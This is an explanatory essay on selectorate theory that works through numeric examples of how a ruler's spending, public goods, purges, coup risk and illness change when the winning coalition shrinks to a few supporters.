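# Selectorate theory when the winning coalition shrinks to a handful

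## Rulers, supporters and the people who could replace them

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how rulers stay in power. Every ruler depends on a group of supporters who could bring the government down by changing sides, and uses money and favours to keep them loyal. The theory's predictions depend mainly on how many supporters the ruler must keep and how many people could replace them. In a large democracy, a ruler needs tens of millions of supporters. In some dictatorships, a ruler needs only a few relatives, generals and party bosses, and there the theory's predictions about spending, corruption and loyalty are most extreme.

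The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith put the theory forward in *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (1999). *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, published the same year, uses it to explain why democracies rarely fight one another. They gave the full statement in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. All this work tries to explain why leaders who bring poverty and misery keep their jobs much longer than leaders who make their countries richer, a pattern they observe in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001).

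Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain bad government by what a ruler has to do to stay in power, rather than by the ruler's wickedness or incompetence. Leopold II, for instance, reigned over an industrialising Belgium with an elected parliament, and over the Congo through the Force Publique, the armed force they describe as his winning coalition there. He had different people to satisfy in each place, and his record in Belgium was very different from his record in the Congo. The comparison is only suggestive, since the Congo was also a distant colony that Leopold never visited.

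### Who counts

Everyone who lives under a government is a resident. The selectorate (S) is made up of the residents who have some say, on paper or in practice, in choosing the ruler, and the ruler can recruit supporters from among them. Residents outside the selectorate have almost no part in the original model. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) point out in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* that these residents can do little in that model except work less when taxes rise, and that only a later revision of the model added revolution.

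The winning coalition is the smallest group of selectorate members whose support keeps the ruler in office, and W is its size. W does not count the ruler, so a dictator who needs two generals and a police chief has a W of three. Each of those three is an essential supporter.

W and S vary separately, and real governments combine them in different ways:

- **Large coalition, large selectorate.** Bill Clinton won the American presidency in 1992 with about 43 percent of the vote. Anything just past 38 percent, George Bush's share, might have been enough, but either figure means tens of millions of people. A prime minister can manage with a smaller fraction: half the legislators, each elected by half the voters in a district, comes to a quarter of the electorate.
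- **Small coalition, large selectorate.** In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult had the vote, yet Saddam's survival depended on the Republican Guard and on his own kinsmen from Tikrit. The Soviet Union belongs here too. Almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership never ran short of substitutes for a disloyal colleague.
- **Small coalition, small selectorate.** When Richard I of England died in 1199, three candidates stood to succeed him, and the choice lay with 197 barons and the pope. Whatever coalition made the next king had to come from those 198. Military juntas work in a similar way, with rank as the entry requirement.

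Selectorate theory is not meant to give democracy, autocracy and monarchy new names. Its definition of a large coalition doesn't include a free press or independent courts, but the theory predicts that a large coalition will lead to both. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) dispute the statistics behind the theory and describe its central claim as the idea that most of democracy's effects really come from the size of the coalition.

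### What a rival can promise

A challenger is a rival who tries to replace the ruler by bidding for the ruler's supporters. In the version of the model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), the challenger must draw away enough of the ruler's supporters to leave fewer than W of them loyal, and must also gather at least W supporters of his own. If he manages only one, the ruler stays.

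A challenger can pay supporters now but cannot guarantee that he will keep paying them once he is in power. In a talk at Harvard, transcribed in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita compared the challenger's offer to an invitation to rob the palace, with no believable promise of a place in the coalition afterwards. Once in office, the new ruler will want people he feels close to. In selectorate theory this closeness, whether it comes from friendship or shared ideology, is called affinity. Supporters already know how close the current ruler feels to them, but they learn this about the challenger only after he has won, when he may no longer need them.

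A supporter's willingness to defect depends partly on the size of the selectorate. Suppose three supporters keep a ruler in power. A defector has three chances in ten of a lasting place under the next ruler if the selectorate consists of ten officers, but only three in ten million if it consists of ten million voters. The resulting reluctance to defect, known as the loyalty norm, grows stronger as the winning coalition shrinks relative to the selectorate. It also suggests why an autocrat might introduce universal suffrage and then rig the vote, because a bigger selectorate makes each supporter feel easier to replace.

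The figure of three in ten million should not be taken too literally, because it assumes that every member of the selectorate carries equal weight. Few generals would believe that a randomly chosen voter could replace them. When the coalition is only a handful of people, the pool of possible replacements is probably far smaller than the electoral roll. Gallagher and Hanson similarly criticize the assumption that all members want the same things, because it makes the composition of the coalition irrelevant. With three supporters, who they are and what they want could matter a good deal.

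### The $1,000 example

Rulers reward supporters with public and private goods. Public goods, such as security against invasion, the rule of law and public health, benefit everyone in the society. Private goods go only to chosen people and include cash, monopolies, well-paid posts, protection from prosecution and permission to take bribes. Rulers can keep whatever they don't spend on these goods.

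Most policies mix public and private goods. An army protects the whole country, but a ruler can give the contract for its boots to a friend at twice the price. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take a subtler example from Robert Bates, a political scientist who studied farm policy in Africa. Many governments there bought crops from all farmers at a fixed low price, then handed out cheap loans, fertiliser and seed. These subsidies let the government choose which farmers to help, whereas a higher crop price would have helped them all.

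To show why the size of the coalition matters, the authors imagine a ruler with $1,000 to spend. The ruler can spend it all on a public good worth $20 to everyone in society, or divide it among the essential supporters. Ten supporters would get $100 each and prefer the cash, but a hundred would get only $10 each and prefer the public good.

Each supporter's share is $1,000 divided by W. When W is 50, the share is $20, which is also what the public good is worth to each supporter, so supporters are indifferent between the two. With one more member, they prefer the public good.

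| Essential supporters | Private goods for each | Public good for each | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $333 | $20 | Private goods |
| 10 | $100 | $20 | Private goods |
| 50 | $20 | $20 | Indifferent |
| 100 | $10 | $20 | Public good |

With three supporters, the public good would have to be worth almost seventeen times as much to each of them before they preferred it to the cash. The number of other people who would benefit does not affect this comparison. In a country of a million, the public good that the three turn down is worth $20 million in all, and the ruler forgoes it to hand out $1,000. A coalition of three would still choose some public goods. For example, defence against an invader who would hang all three is presumably worth more than $333 to each of them.

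The example makes the ruler choose between private payments and the public good, whereas rulers in the full model buy a mixture of the two. It also leaves open how much of the money the supporters receive. To beat the public good, a ruler with three supporters needs to pay each of them only a little over $20. At $21 each, the ruler spends $63 and keeps $937. The ruler has to pay more if a challenger could promise the same three people the entire $1,000, and how much more depends on how much they trust that promise to last.

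### Essential supporters, inner circles and enforcers

When people say a dictator depends on "a handful of people", they may mean any of three groups. The first is W, the supporters the ruler cannot do without. The second is the inner circle, everyone the ruler rewards with private goods, which may include people the ruler could safely lose. The third is the soldiers, police officers and officials who carry out orders, who usually number in the thousands.

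A ruler may keep an inner circle larger than W as insurance. If he needs three supporters and has exactly three, losing one leaves him short. If he has five, a rival has to detach three. In the basic model the two extra members give him no protection, because the challenger must find three supporters of his own anyway. Only a sixth member would force the challenger to recruit an extra person. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect that rulers would add extra members if a rival had only to break up the old coalition and did not have to assemble a new one. A list of the people growing rich around a dictator is therefore a poor guide to W, since it may include more supporters than he needs.

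The 2001 article offers a more useful two-part test for deciding who is essential. Supporters are essential if their defection would bring down the ruler and if no one could replace them quickly enough to prevent it. A private who refuses to fire on a crowd fails both parts, because the soldier beside him can fire and the army can replace him by morning. The commander of the only armoured brigade near the capital may well pass.

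The test also determines how to count people who act in blocs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that in many Indian constituencies a local patron can deliver a block of votes, so politicians need to satisfy the patron more than the voters. The coalition is therefore smaller than the vote count suggests. Likewise, if a general can reliably deliver 10,000 troops, the general counts towards W and the troops do not. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are not clear about this distinction when they call Saddam's coalition tiny but include the Republican Guard, a force of several divisions. The coalition is tiny only if one counts the Guard's commanders and not its troops.

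A ruler can have a winning coalition (W) of three only as long as those three can reliably get thousands of others to follow orders, a condition that automated forces might remove. Ten thousand police officers may each be easy to replace, but nobody can replace all of them in one night. If they decide for themselves whether to obey, their chief cannot guarantee the ruler their obedience. Enforcers below the top therefore count as essential when their refusal, individually or as a unit, could bring down the ruler before anyone found substitutes.

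A recent case occurred in Madagascar in October 2025. After more than two weeks of protests against President Andry Rajoelina, an army unit called CAPSAT declared that it would refuse orders to shoot, then joined the crowds in the capital. According to AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025), the unit consisted of administrative and technical officers, and the force accused of killing protesters was the gendarmerie. CAPSAT told other units to refuse as well and claimed command of the whole military. By the next day Rajoelina had reportedly fled, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025), and the unit's colonel became interim president.

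The gendarmerie did the shooting, but the unit that mattered more was CAPSAT, which managed personnel and supplies. CAPSAT's 2009 mutiny had helped put Rajoelina in power, which was a warning that it could also help remove him. It is hard to say whether CAPSAT could have toppled him without the crowds, or if the other units had obeyed him and moved against it.

That uncertainty is common. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, also by Gallagher and Hanson, questions how useful the concepts of selectorate and winning coalition are in autocracies where formal rules for replacing a ruler are missing or do not matter. Without such rules, outsiders have to infer the size of W from who commands what and from past mutinies, and the ruler may be guessing too.

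## What the basic model predicts as the coalition falls to a few

In the 2002 model, everyone knows both W and S, although a real ruler's essential supporters are hard to count. With the two numbers fixed, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can work out how much a ruler must spend to stay in power, how he splits the money between public and private goods, and how both change as W falls to three people or to one.

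### One round of the game

The game goes on for ever in rounds, and whoever rules has the same budget, R, in each. A round has three steps:

1. The ruler names his coalition and makes an offer, which consists of some public goods for everyone and an equal private payment to each member. He keeps whatever he does not spend.
2. A challenger sees this offer, names a coalition of his own and makes a counter-offer. He gets only one attempt, and he values office for its own sake as well as for the money, so he will promise to spend all of R if he has to.
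3. Every member of the selectorate chooses between the two at the same moment. The winner carries out his offer, and the loser leaves the game for good.

When W is three, the challenger needs only one of the ruler's supporters, so he approaches the one who likes the ruler least and fills the other two places with outsiders. Outsiders will join for little, because the ruler gives them only public goods. The ruler therefore pays just enough to keep his least friendly supporter from leaving. The other two get the same payment and like the ruler more, so they stay as well.

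The challenger's promise of the whole budget covers only one round. After that, the defector has only the W/S chance, described earlier, of a lasting place in the coalition. The ruler's current supporters don't risk being dropped, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that he will keep them in every later round.

The basic model also assumes that nobody's strategy depends on what happened in earlier rounds, a restriction known as Markov perfect equilibrium. A challenger therefore cannot build a reputation for looking after the people who put him in power. This seems harmless in an electorate of millions. But three generals who have known the challenger for thirty years may have good reason to trust him, which would make him more dangerous to the incumbent than the model allows.

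### The survival condition

A supporter who stays receives the ruler's offer in this round and in every later one. A defector receives the challenger's much larger offer once, and after that either a place under the new ruler or only the public goods. The ruler spends the smallest amount, m, that leaves his least friendly supporter indifferent between staying and defecting. When affinities are close to zero, that amount satisfies

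(1 − δW/S) · v(m,W) − δ(1 − W/S) · u(m,W) = (1 − δ) · v(R,W)

where

- m is what the ruler spends each round, out of a budget of R;
- v(m,W) is what a coalition member gets from that spending each round, in public and private goods together, when the ruler divides it in the way members like best;
- u(m,W) is the value of the public goods alone, which is all that people outside the coalition get;
- δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and measures patience (at 0.9, a reward in the next round is worth nine-tenths of the same reward now);
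- W/S is a defector's chance of a place in the new ruler's lasting coalition.

The right-hand side is the defector's windfall, which the factor (1 − δ) converts to an equivalent income per round. The left-hand side is the value of a secure place in the coalition minus what the defector could expect from the new ruler in later rounds. If W is tiny compared with S, the defector can expect little more than the public goods in those rounds.

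The condition applies to coalitions of up to about half the selectorate. A ruler who needs more than that does better to stop the challenger from assembling W supporters, and W and S then have the opposite effects on spending. The result would also change if the supporters were fond enough of the ruler that he could keep them without giving them anything. This exception matters more for a handful than for a large coalition, because a ruler who needs only three supporters may well be able to find three that close to him, such as brothers.

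In equilibrium, the ruler always survives and the same W people stay in the coalition forever. There are no purges or successful coups. Supporters risk exclusion only if they defect, and nobody does. The model therefore cannot show directly that small coalitions lead to long reigns. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that they do, because the ruler can use unspent money to buy back supporters in a crisis.

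### Five coalition sizes

These effects run in the same direction for many different tastes, but calculating their size requires a specific formula for how much people value the goods. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) uses square roots in a later version of the model, and the same form works here. If x is the amount of public goods and g is each member's private payment, a member gets √x + √g, so each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

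Let p be the price of one unit of public goods, while a unit of private goods costs $1 for each person who receives it. The best mix for coalition members then puts a share W/(W + p) of spending into public goods, and the survival condition becomes

√(m/R) = (1 − δ) / [1 − δW/S − δ(1 − W/S) · W/(W + p)]

The table uses a selectorate of 1,000, a price p of $100, a discount factor of 0.9 and a budget of $1 million. The last two columns give the value of the goods in each round, measured by the square-root formula.

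| W | Share of budget spent | Public share of spending | Private payment to each member | Value to a member | Value to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32.7% | 83% | $109 | 62.6 | 52.2 |
| 100 | 3.9% | 50% | $196 | 28.0 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 9% | $1,098 | 36.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.06% | 3% | $3,431 | 60.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.02% | 1% | $10,098 | 101.5 | 1.0 |

Outsiders become worse off each time the coalition shrinks. A ruler with 500 supporters spends about $272,000 on public goods, while a ruler with three spends $309. A member of the 500-person coalition gets only a fifth more value than an outsider, but each member of the three-person coalition gets more than thirty times as much. A defector risks losing this advantage, which is why the loyalty norm is so strong in small coalitions.

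Nineteenth-century British elections offer a rough parallel, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take from the political scientist Gary Cox. Early in the century, some districts had only a handful of voters, and members of parliament could bribe them or promote private bills on their behalf. Reform created much larger districts, with too many voters to win over with such favours, and both practices declined as government policy took their place. Many other things also changed in Britain in those decades.

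The authors also expect corruption to rise as the coalition shrinks. A ruler with few supporters gains little from rooting out corruption, since honest administration is a public good. He may also let supporters steal as a form of pay, because where the state collects taxes badly, this is cheaper than raising the money and handing it over. Finally, he can steal the unspent budget himself.

### Why spending levels off

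The ruler's spending falls by almost nine-tenths as the coalition shrinks from 500 supporters to 100, but by less than a sixth as it shrinks from ten to one. The ruler can spend less on supporters when a defector has little chance of a place in a later coalition and when most rewards are private. At W = 10, a defector's chance is already one in a hundred and private goods make up 91 percent of spending, so shrinking the coalition further can hardly make supporters more loyal.

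The size of the selectorate stops mattering for the same reason. For a ruler with three supporters, expanding the selectorate from 1,000 people to a million lowers spending only from 1.06 to 1.05 percent of the budget. Universal suffrage with a rigged vote would therefore save almost nothing for a ruler who already has a thousand officers to choose from. It would help a ruler who draws his three supporters from a pool of ten, since he has to spend nearly twice as much as a ruler with a pool of 1,000.

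The challenger can still offer a windfall, however few supporters there are. In the example with three supporters, he can offer the least friendly one about $324,000 in cash, against $3,431 a round from the ruler. The supporter turns him down because defecting is worth no more than staying. The windfall and the public goods that come with it are worth 586, and everything the supporter could expect afterwards adds 17, for a total of 603. Staying is worth 60.3 a round, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes that worth ten rounds' value, also 603.

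It is hard to believe that a general would refuse almost a hundred years' pay, if a round is a year. The result depends on two choices in the example, the square root and the supporter's patience. A permanent place counts as ten rounds, so each round needs to be worth only a tenth of the windfall, and under a square root a tenth of the value costs a hundredth of the money. If supporters were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5, the ruler would have to spend 26 percent of the budget on his three supporters instead of 1 percent. The more supporters care about the future, the less the ruler has to give them now. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues emphasise this effect because it contradicts much of the literature on cooperation.

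The model also assumes that people consume what they receive in the same round. A general who could invest $324,000 abroad, at a rate of interest that just offset his impatience, could draw about $32,000 a round forever. The ruler would have to pay him something close to that each round to keep his support, which for three supporters comes to roughly 10 percent of the budget. The model gives good reason to expect that spending on supporters will not fall to zero, but the figure of 1 percent deserves little weight.

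Even the levelling off depends on how the challenger pays. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of lecture slides, presents a simpler, single-round version in which each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. The challenger cannot guarantee even the first payment, and everyone in the selectorate, including the defector, has the same W/S chance of being paid. As long as the public good costs more than W, the ruler supplies none of it and pays each supporter the same amount whatever the coalition's size. A coalition of three therefore costs three-tenths as much as a coalition of ten, and its members are paid no more.

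The two versions differ on whether a plotter can pay his backers on the day he takes over. If he can, a handful of supporters will be expensive per person, because he can divide the whole treasury among very few people. A plotter who has just captured the central bank can probably pay a few generals at once, while one who has only promised them posts in a future government is closer to the challenger in the slides.

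### Who gains from a smaller coalition

The ruler always prefers a smaller W, and everyone outside the coalition prefers a larger one. Coalition members lose at first as W shrinks, but gain once it is small enough. In the example, the value of a place in the coalition falls from 62.6 with 500 members to a low of about 26 with 51 members, then rises to 101.5 for a single supporter.

Shrinking the coalition strengthens the loyalty norm, so the ruler spends less in total on the members who remain, but it also leaves fewer people to share that spending. Above 51 members, the drop in spending outweighs the smaller number of shares, and remaining members lose. Below 51, spending barely falls any further, so members gain from further shrinkage as long as they stay in.

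Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same lopsided dip using different numbers, and use it to explain relations between kings and courts. Members of a small court agree with the king that it should not grow, because newcomers would reduce each member's share. If the court grows past the low point, its members begin to want further growth because it would force the king to work harder for them, but the king still does not want it.

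The low point depends much more on the price of public goods than on the size of the selectorate. A selectorate of a million moves it only from 51 to 59, while doubling the price p moves it to about 90. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's version, it is at 377. A coalition of three is well below the low point in all these cases, so its members should share the ruler's wish to keep newcomers out.

The three supporters gain less from the arrangement than the ruler does. Each gets 60.3 a round, slightly less than a member of the coalition of 500, while the ruler keeps $989,000 with three supporters and $673,000 with 500. In this example, the people around a dictator would be about as well off as ordinary members of a bare majority, if they could move to that larger coalition in one step and be sure of a place in it. Their private payments make them look privileged beside their fellow citizens,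 but most of the money that a small coalition saves goes to the ruler.

Coalition members would also not welcome a reduction if they did not know who would survive it. Suppose a ruler with ten supporters plans to keep three, chosen at random. Each supporter has a three-in-ten chance of receiving 60.3 and a seven-in-ten chance of receiving 1.8, which averages about 19, well below the 36.4 they have now. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude more generally that coalition members, on average, oppose a purge even when the survivors would profit. A ruler who wants a purge therefore has to act before the members can respond.

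### Whether supporters' choices count

The core assumptions alone do not guarantee that a ruler with a large coalition will supply more public goods than one with a small coalition. Suppose a challenger needs the support of 500 of 1,000 people. If everyone expects everyone else to back the ruler, no single person can change the result by switching. Each person then loses nothing by backing the ruler, whatever he offers, so he can stay in power while spending nothing.

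Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues exclude this outcome by requiring people to choose as if their own choice mattered. Most voting models require the same, and would allow almost any election result otherwise. But this is an extra assumption about behaviour, and a strong one in a large electorate, where people know that one vote will almost never decide anything.

The assumption that one supporter's choice decides whether the ruler stays is much more plausible when the coalition is a handful. It is true of a sole supporter. With three supporters, the least friendly one decides once two outsiders have joined the challenger, and outsiders have a strong reason to join because they receive almost nothing from the ruler. The objection therefore barely weakens the prediction that a ruler must pay his few supporters. It matters more for large coalitions, because a ruler with millions of supporters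 may be able to give them less than the amount in the table.

### When public goods pay for themselves

In the example, a ruler with one supporter spends about $100 of his $1 million on public goods. This is partly because his budget is fixed, so roads, courts and clinics bring him no extra revenue. The economist Mancur Olson assumed the opposite in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), and argued that even a purely selfish dictator will supply public goods because he can tax the income they create.

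Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily but used his army to suppress other bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the gangs that came, robbed and left. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. A stationary bandit can tax the same people every year, so he takes only part of what they produce and protects them from other thieves. He sets the tax rate that brings in the most revenue, and he spends on public goods until the last dollar spent brings in one dollar of tax.

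The ruler still spends less on public goods than would be best for everyone else. If he collects a third of national income, he will pay for a public good only when it adds at least $3 to national income for every $1 it costs. He would refuse a $1 million irrigation scheme that raised incomes by $2 million, because his share would be about $670,000. Olson nevertheless thinks such rule often brings colossal gains over anarchy, and he credits stationary bandits with much of the progress of civilisation before the French Revolution.

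Olson and Martin McGuire later developed a version of this argument. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues object that it leaves out any challenger to the ruler, so it shows which policy makes the ruling group richest, but not what the group must do to stay in power or how much the ruler can keep for himself. The objection is fair, but it does not show that a secure ruler would neglect the roads his tax revenue depends on.

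The fuller answer came when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith let public goods raise production and tax revenue. A ruler with many supporters then goes beyond Olson's stopping point, because his supporters value the public goods for themselves. As W shrinks, that reason fades, and the ruler's best policy approaches Olson's rule. If N people pay tax at rate r, and x units of public goods allow each of them to produce φ(x), he stops where

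N · r · φ′(x) = p

so that the extra tax from one more unit just covers its price.

Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, uses their illustrative values of 10,000 taxpayers, a tax rate of one half, a price of 200 per unit of public goods, and production equal to the square root of x, the quantity of public goods. Olson's rule then gives about 156 units, which cost 31,250 and bring in 62,500 in tax. If the government has only another 1,000 from other sources, public goods take almost half of all revenue even with the smallest possible coalition. In the fixed-budget example, public goods took a hundredth of the ruler's spending, which was itself only a hundredth of the budget.

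So the prediction that a ruler with a handful of supporters will neglect the public depends on where his money comes from. If the same government received 1,000,000 from oil or foreign aid, the 156 units would cost it only 3 percent of its revenue, and it would have no financial reason to supply more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call such income "free resources" because it does not depend on people's willingness to work.

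They also distinguish between kinds of public goods. A free press and freedom of assembly make people more productive but also help them organise a revolt. In their worked example, rulers with fewer than 39 supporters face no credible threat of revolution. Many people would like a different government but lack the public goods they would need to bring one about. A ruler who depends on taxes therefore has reason to build roads and clinics, but much less reason to permit newspapers.

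Olson's theory and selectorate theory largely agree on taxation. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rulers with small coalitions to collect as much revenue as they can, since they can compensate a few supporters for high taxes or exempt them. The theories differ on the effects of patience. In Olson's theory, a ruler who expects to last protects his subjects' property, while one who expects to fall soon seizes any asset worth more than the tax he could collect on it before then. In the selectorate model, patience among supporters lets the ruler pay them less. A long and secure reign could therefore be good for public works and bad for the supporters' income, and neither theory alone accounts for both effects.

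### When supporters doubt the ruler

The low payments in the table also depend on supporters being certain that the ruler will keep them in the coalition. Zeilberger drops this assumption. At the opposite extreme, supporters are as unsure of their future under the present ruler as they would be under a challenger. They then have no reason to discount the challenger's promises more heavily than the ruler's, so the ruler must match the challenger's full offer and keeps nothing. Zeilberger finds that the change matters most for small coalitions, where the ruler's advantage was greatest.

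Most rulers fall somewhere between the two extremes, and the worked example shows roughly how quickly the required spending rises as supporters become less secure. Suppose each of three supporters expects some risk of losing his place for good in every future round, and expects the same risk under any later ruler. The ruler has to spend 1.06 percent of the budget if there is no risk, 3.8 percent if the risk is one in ten, and 31 percent if it is one in two. A ruler who occasionally dismisses a supporter can therefore still keep nearly all of the budget, but he has to pay supporters heavily if they expect to be gone within a year or two.

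Frightened supporters may be better paid if they survive. Zeilberger infers that some members of a ruling group may tolerate purges of their colleagues, or even stir up instability, because it raises the price of their own support. This seems to conflict with the finding that members on average oppose purges, but both can be true if those who tolerate a purge think they are safer than the rest.

The historical support is thin. Zeilberger offers a short list of purge-prone dictatorships, including those of Stalin and Idi Amin, and notes that they were corrupt and inefficient, as one would expect if their rulers had to hand out more private goods. But the same model also predicts more public goods, and Stalin and Amin are poor examples of that. Perhaps terror had weakened potential challengers so much that supporters still saw the ruler as the safer choice.

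Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. They assume for simplicity that a new ruler discovers his affinities at once, but acknowledge that this really takes years. Until then his supporters cannot be sure of their places, and his coalition is relatively unstable. As they learn that he will keep them, the loyalty norm strengthens and his risk of removal falls. On this account, a ruler with three supporters is most at risk soon after taking power, when he has to pay them most and they have least reason to believe he will keep them.

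## Coups, purges and loyal but incompetent advisers in later models

The basic model cannot show this early danger directly, because its rulers never fall. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added public revolts to the model in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. In *Political Succession* (2017), they added coups, along with sudden shocks to the ruler's health, the economy or the government's revenue. The ruler can respond with a purge, a wider coalition, more public goods or larger private rewards.

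### When to purge and when to widen the coalition

In this model, a purge lowers W, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler who needs three supporters still needs three if he fires a general and promotes the deputy, but he needs only two if he breaks up the general's command and gives its troops to the other two supporters.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that a ruler who mainly fears a coup should shrink his coalition, while one who mainly fears a revolt should widen it. Shrinking the coalition lets him get rid of people he suspects and give their rewards to those who remain. Widening it forces him to supply more public goods, and people who already enjoy these have less to gain from overthrowing him. He may also widen the coalition if he thinks his supporters are about to join the rebels.

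If both threats are serious, the ruler has to guess which is worse. A purge does nothing to prevent a popular revolt, and widening the coalition lowers the pay of supporters who may already be plotting. A ruler with only a handful of supporters should usually purge, because people under so small a coalition rarely have the freedom to organise and most of the danger comes from those around him.

Each threat also makes the other more likely. Supporters stay loyal because they expect the ruler to keep paying them. Once they think a revolt may succeed, they have less reason to put it down, which makes it more likely to succeed. They may also remove the ruler themselves to save their own positions. In 2019, after weeks of mass protests, the men around Abdelaziz Bouteflika in Algeria and Omar al-Bashir in Sudan forced them out.

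Rulers in the model often foresee coups and prevent them. The coups that do happen should be hard to predict, since any sign that would have warned an observer would have warned the ruler too. This makes the theory difficult to test, because a year without a coup could mean either that supporters were loyal or that the ruler purged them in time. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore estimate each ruler's risk of a coup or revolt, then check whether W changes afterwards.

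### Why survivors may approve of a purge

When the coalition is near the size at which members' rewards are lowest, which was 51 members in the earlier example, those who keep their places can benefit from either a purge or a large expansion. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore expect institutions to be least stable around that size.

If a coalition starts well above the low point, a purge has to be deep to leave the survivors better off. In a coalition of 100, a cut to 51 would leave the survivors worse off, and they would gain only if the ruler cut the coalition to 24 or fewer.

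Members of a very small coalition have much less reason to widen it. In the same example, a coalition of three would have to grow to 475 before the original members were as well off as they had been, so a modest expansion would leave them worse off.

Supporters who are unsure of surviving a purge may decide to strike first.

### Which small coalitions face coups

Smith's *Three Roads to a Coup* describes this kind of coup and two others. Elites may depose a ruler to prevent a revolution, which would fit Algeria and Sudan. They may also depose a ruler who pays them too little, because they expect more from his successor.

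Coups to forestall a purge, oddly, tend to follow unusually generous pay. In Smith's model, a ruler who overpays his supporters is often about to shrink the coalition, and those who recognise the sign move against him before he can. He may be overpaying to secure the help of the people he plans to keep. A nervous ruler therefore cannot always make himself safer by raising pay, since an unexplained rise may alarm the people who receive it.

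*Coups* (2025) further extends selectorate theory to examine the conditions that make coups likely. These include a weak economy and a winning coalition close to the size that gives its members least, which puts "small or intermediate-sized" coalitions at risk.

The coup prediction and the basic model mostly concern coalitions of different sizes, though they seem to contradict each other. In the basic model, small coalitions are best for the ruler and presumably make him safest, and their advantage is greatest at one, three or ten supporters. The coup prediction concerns coalitions near the low point, which was at 51 or more supporters in the earlier examples. That is small compared with a national electorate but much more than a handful. In the example, a member of a coalition of three gets more than twice what he would get at the low point.

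The low point could fall at a coalition of a handful only if public goods were very cheap. If the selectorate in the example is very large, the low point comes at roughly 0.6p supporters, where p is the price of one unit of public goods. For the low point to come at three supporters, p would have to be about $5 instead of $100. A unit of public goods for the whole country would then cost no more than a unit of private goods for five people.

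The 2022 article also predicts more coups and revolts at intermediate coalition sizes than at either extreme. But a ruler with three supporters is safe only if he is healthy and has been in power long enough to choose them himself.

### New rulers and dying rulers

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, give a formula for the ruler's advantage over a challenger. Adapted to the endless rounds of the earlier example, it is

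advantage = [δ/(1 − δ)] · (k − W/S) · (v − u)

Here k is a supporter's chance of a lasting place under the present ruler, and v − u is again how much more a member gets each round than an outsider. The first factor is the combined weight of all future rounds, which is 9 when δ is 0.9.

A new ruler, whether a dictator or a prime minister, is still learning which supporters he likes and trusts, so k is barely higher than W/S and he has almost no advantage. Once he has replaced the people he distrusts, k is close to 1. In the example, his advantage is then 526 if he has three supporters and 47 if he has 500.

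The advantage also protects him against bad luck. A lost war or a recession makes every supporter think less of him, but he can stay in power if the damage is smaller than his advantage. An established dictator can therefore survive disasters that would drive a democratic leader from office. A new dictator has no such protection, and the supporters he wants to drop have just shown that they can bring down a government.

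In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita expect total benefits to fall the longer a ruler stays in power, and private goods to make up a growing share of them.

Illness reduces the ruler's advantage because he can't keep his promises to supporters if he dies. If h is his chance of living to the next round, a supporter's chance of a lasting place falls to h + (1 − h) · W/S, and the ruler's advantage is h times what it was. The table shows what the ruler in the example would have to spend in the current round, assuming he is well established and any successor is healthy.

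| Ruler's chance of living to the next round | Share of budget needed with 3 supporters | Share of budget needed with 500 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.1% | 33% |
| 9 in 10 | 3.7% | 38% |
| 1 in 2 | 30% | 62% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

If a ruler is ill and has an even chance of dying, three supporters cost him almost 29 times as much, while 500 cost not quite twice as much. The ruler with three can still afford them because he was keeping nearly the whole budget. But he has lost half his protection against bad luck, and he has good reason to hide his illness.

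Robert Mugabe's fall in Zimbabwe fits this account. He kept the army and the elite on his side for 37 years while the economy collapsed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect economic shocks to cause revolts more often than coups, because a ruler can pay his supporters first and leave less for the public. They attribute Mugabe's removal to his failing health and to fears that his wife would succeed him. A trusted heir would reassure supporters, but Mugabe's supporters apparently expected to lose out under his wife.

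A dying ruler may also widen the coalition, because the new supporters help him now and his successor bears most of the cost of satisfying them.

### Executing or sparing a rival

The winner of a struggle for power also has to decide what to do with the loser. A rival who lives may try again, so executing him gives the ruler some peace. But it also gives the ruler a reputation as a killer, which makes whoever defeats him later more afraid to let him live. In *The Killing Game* (2015), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this choice, assuming that the ruler cannot affect his odds of winning the next struggle. In some equilibria, a winner who has killed before becomes more likely to kill again with each struggle, at least for a while.

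*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reduces the history of each ruler or rival to whether he has ever had a rival killed. A ruler who has done so always kills the next loser, because he has no reputation left to protect. A ruler with a clean record kills a rival with a bad one, since that rival would kill him if he returned. He spares such a rival only if the rival is likely to die soon anyway.

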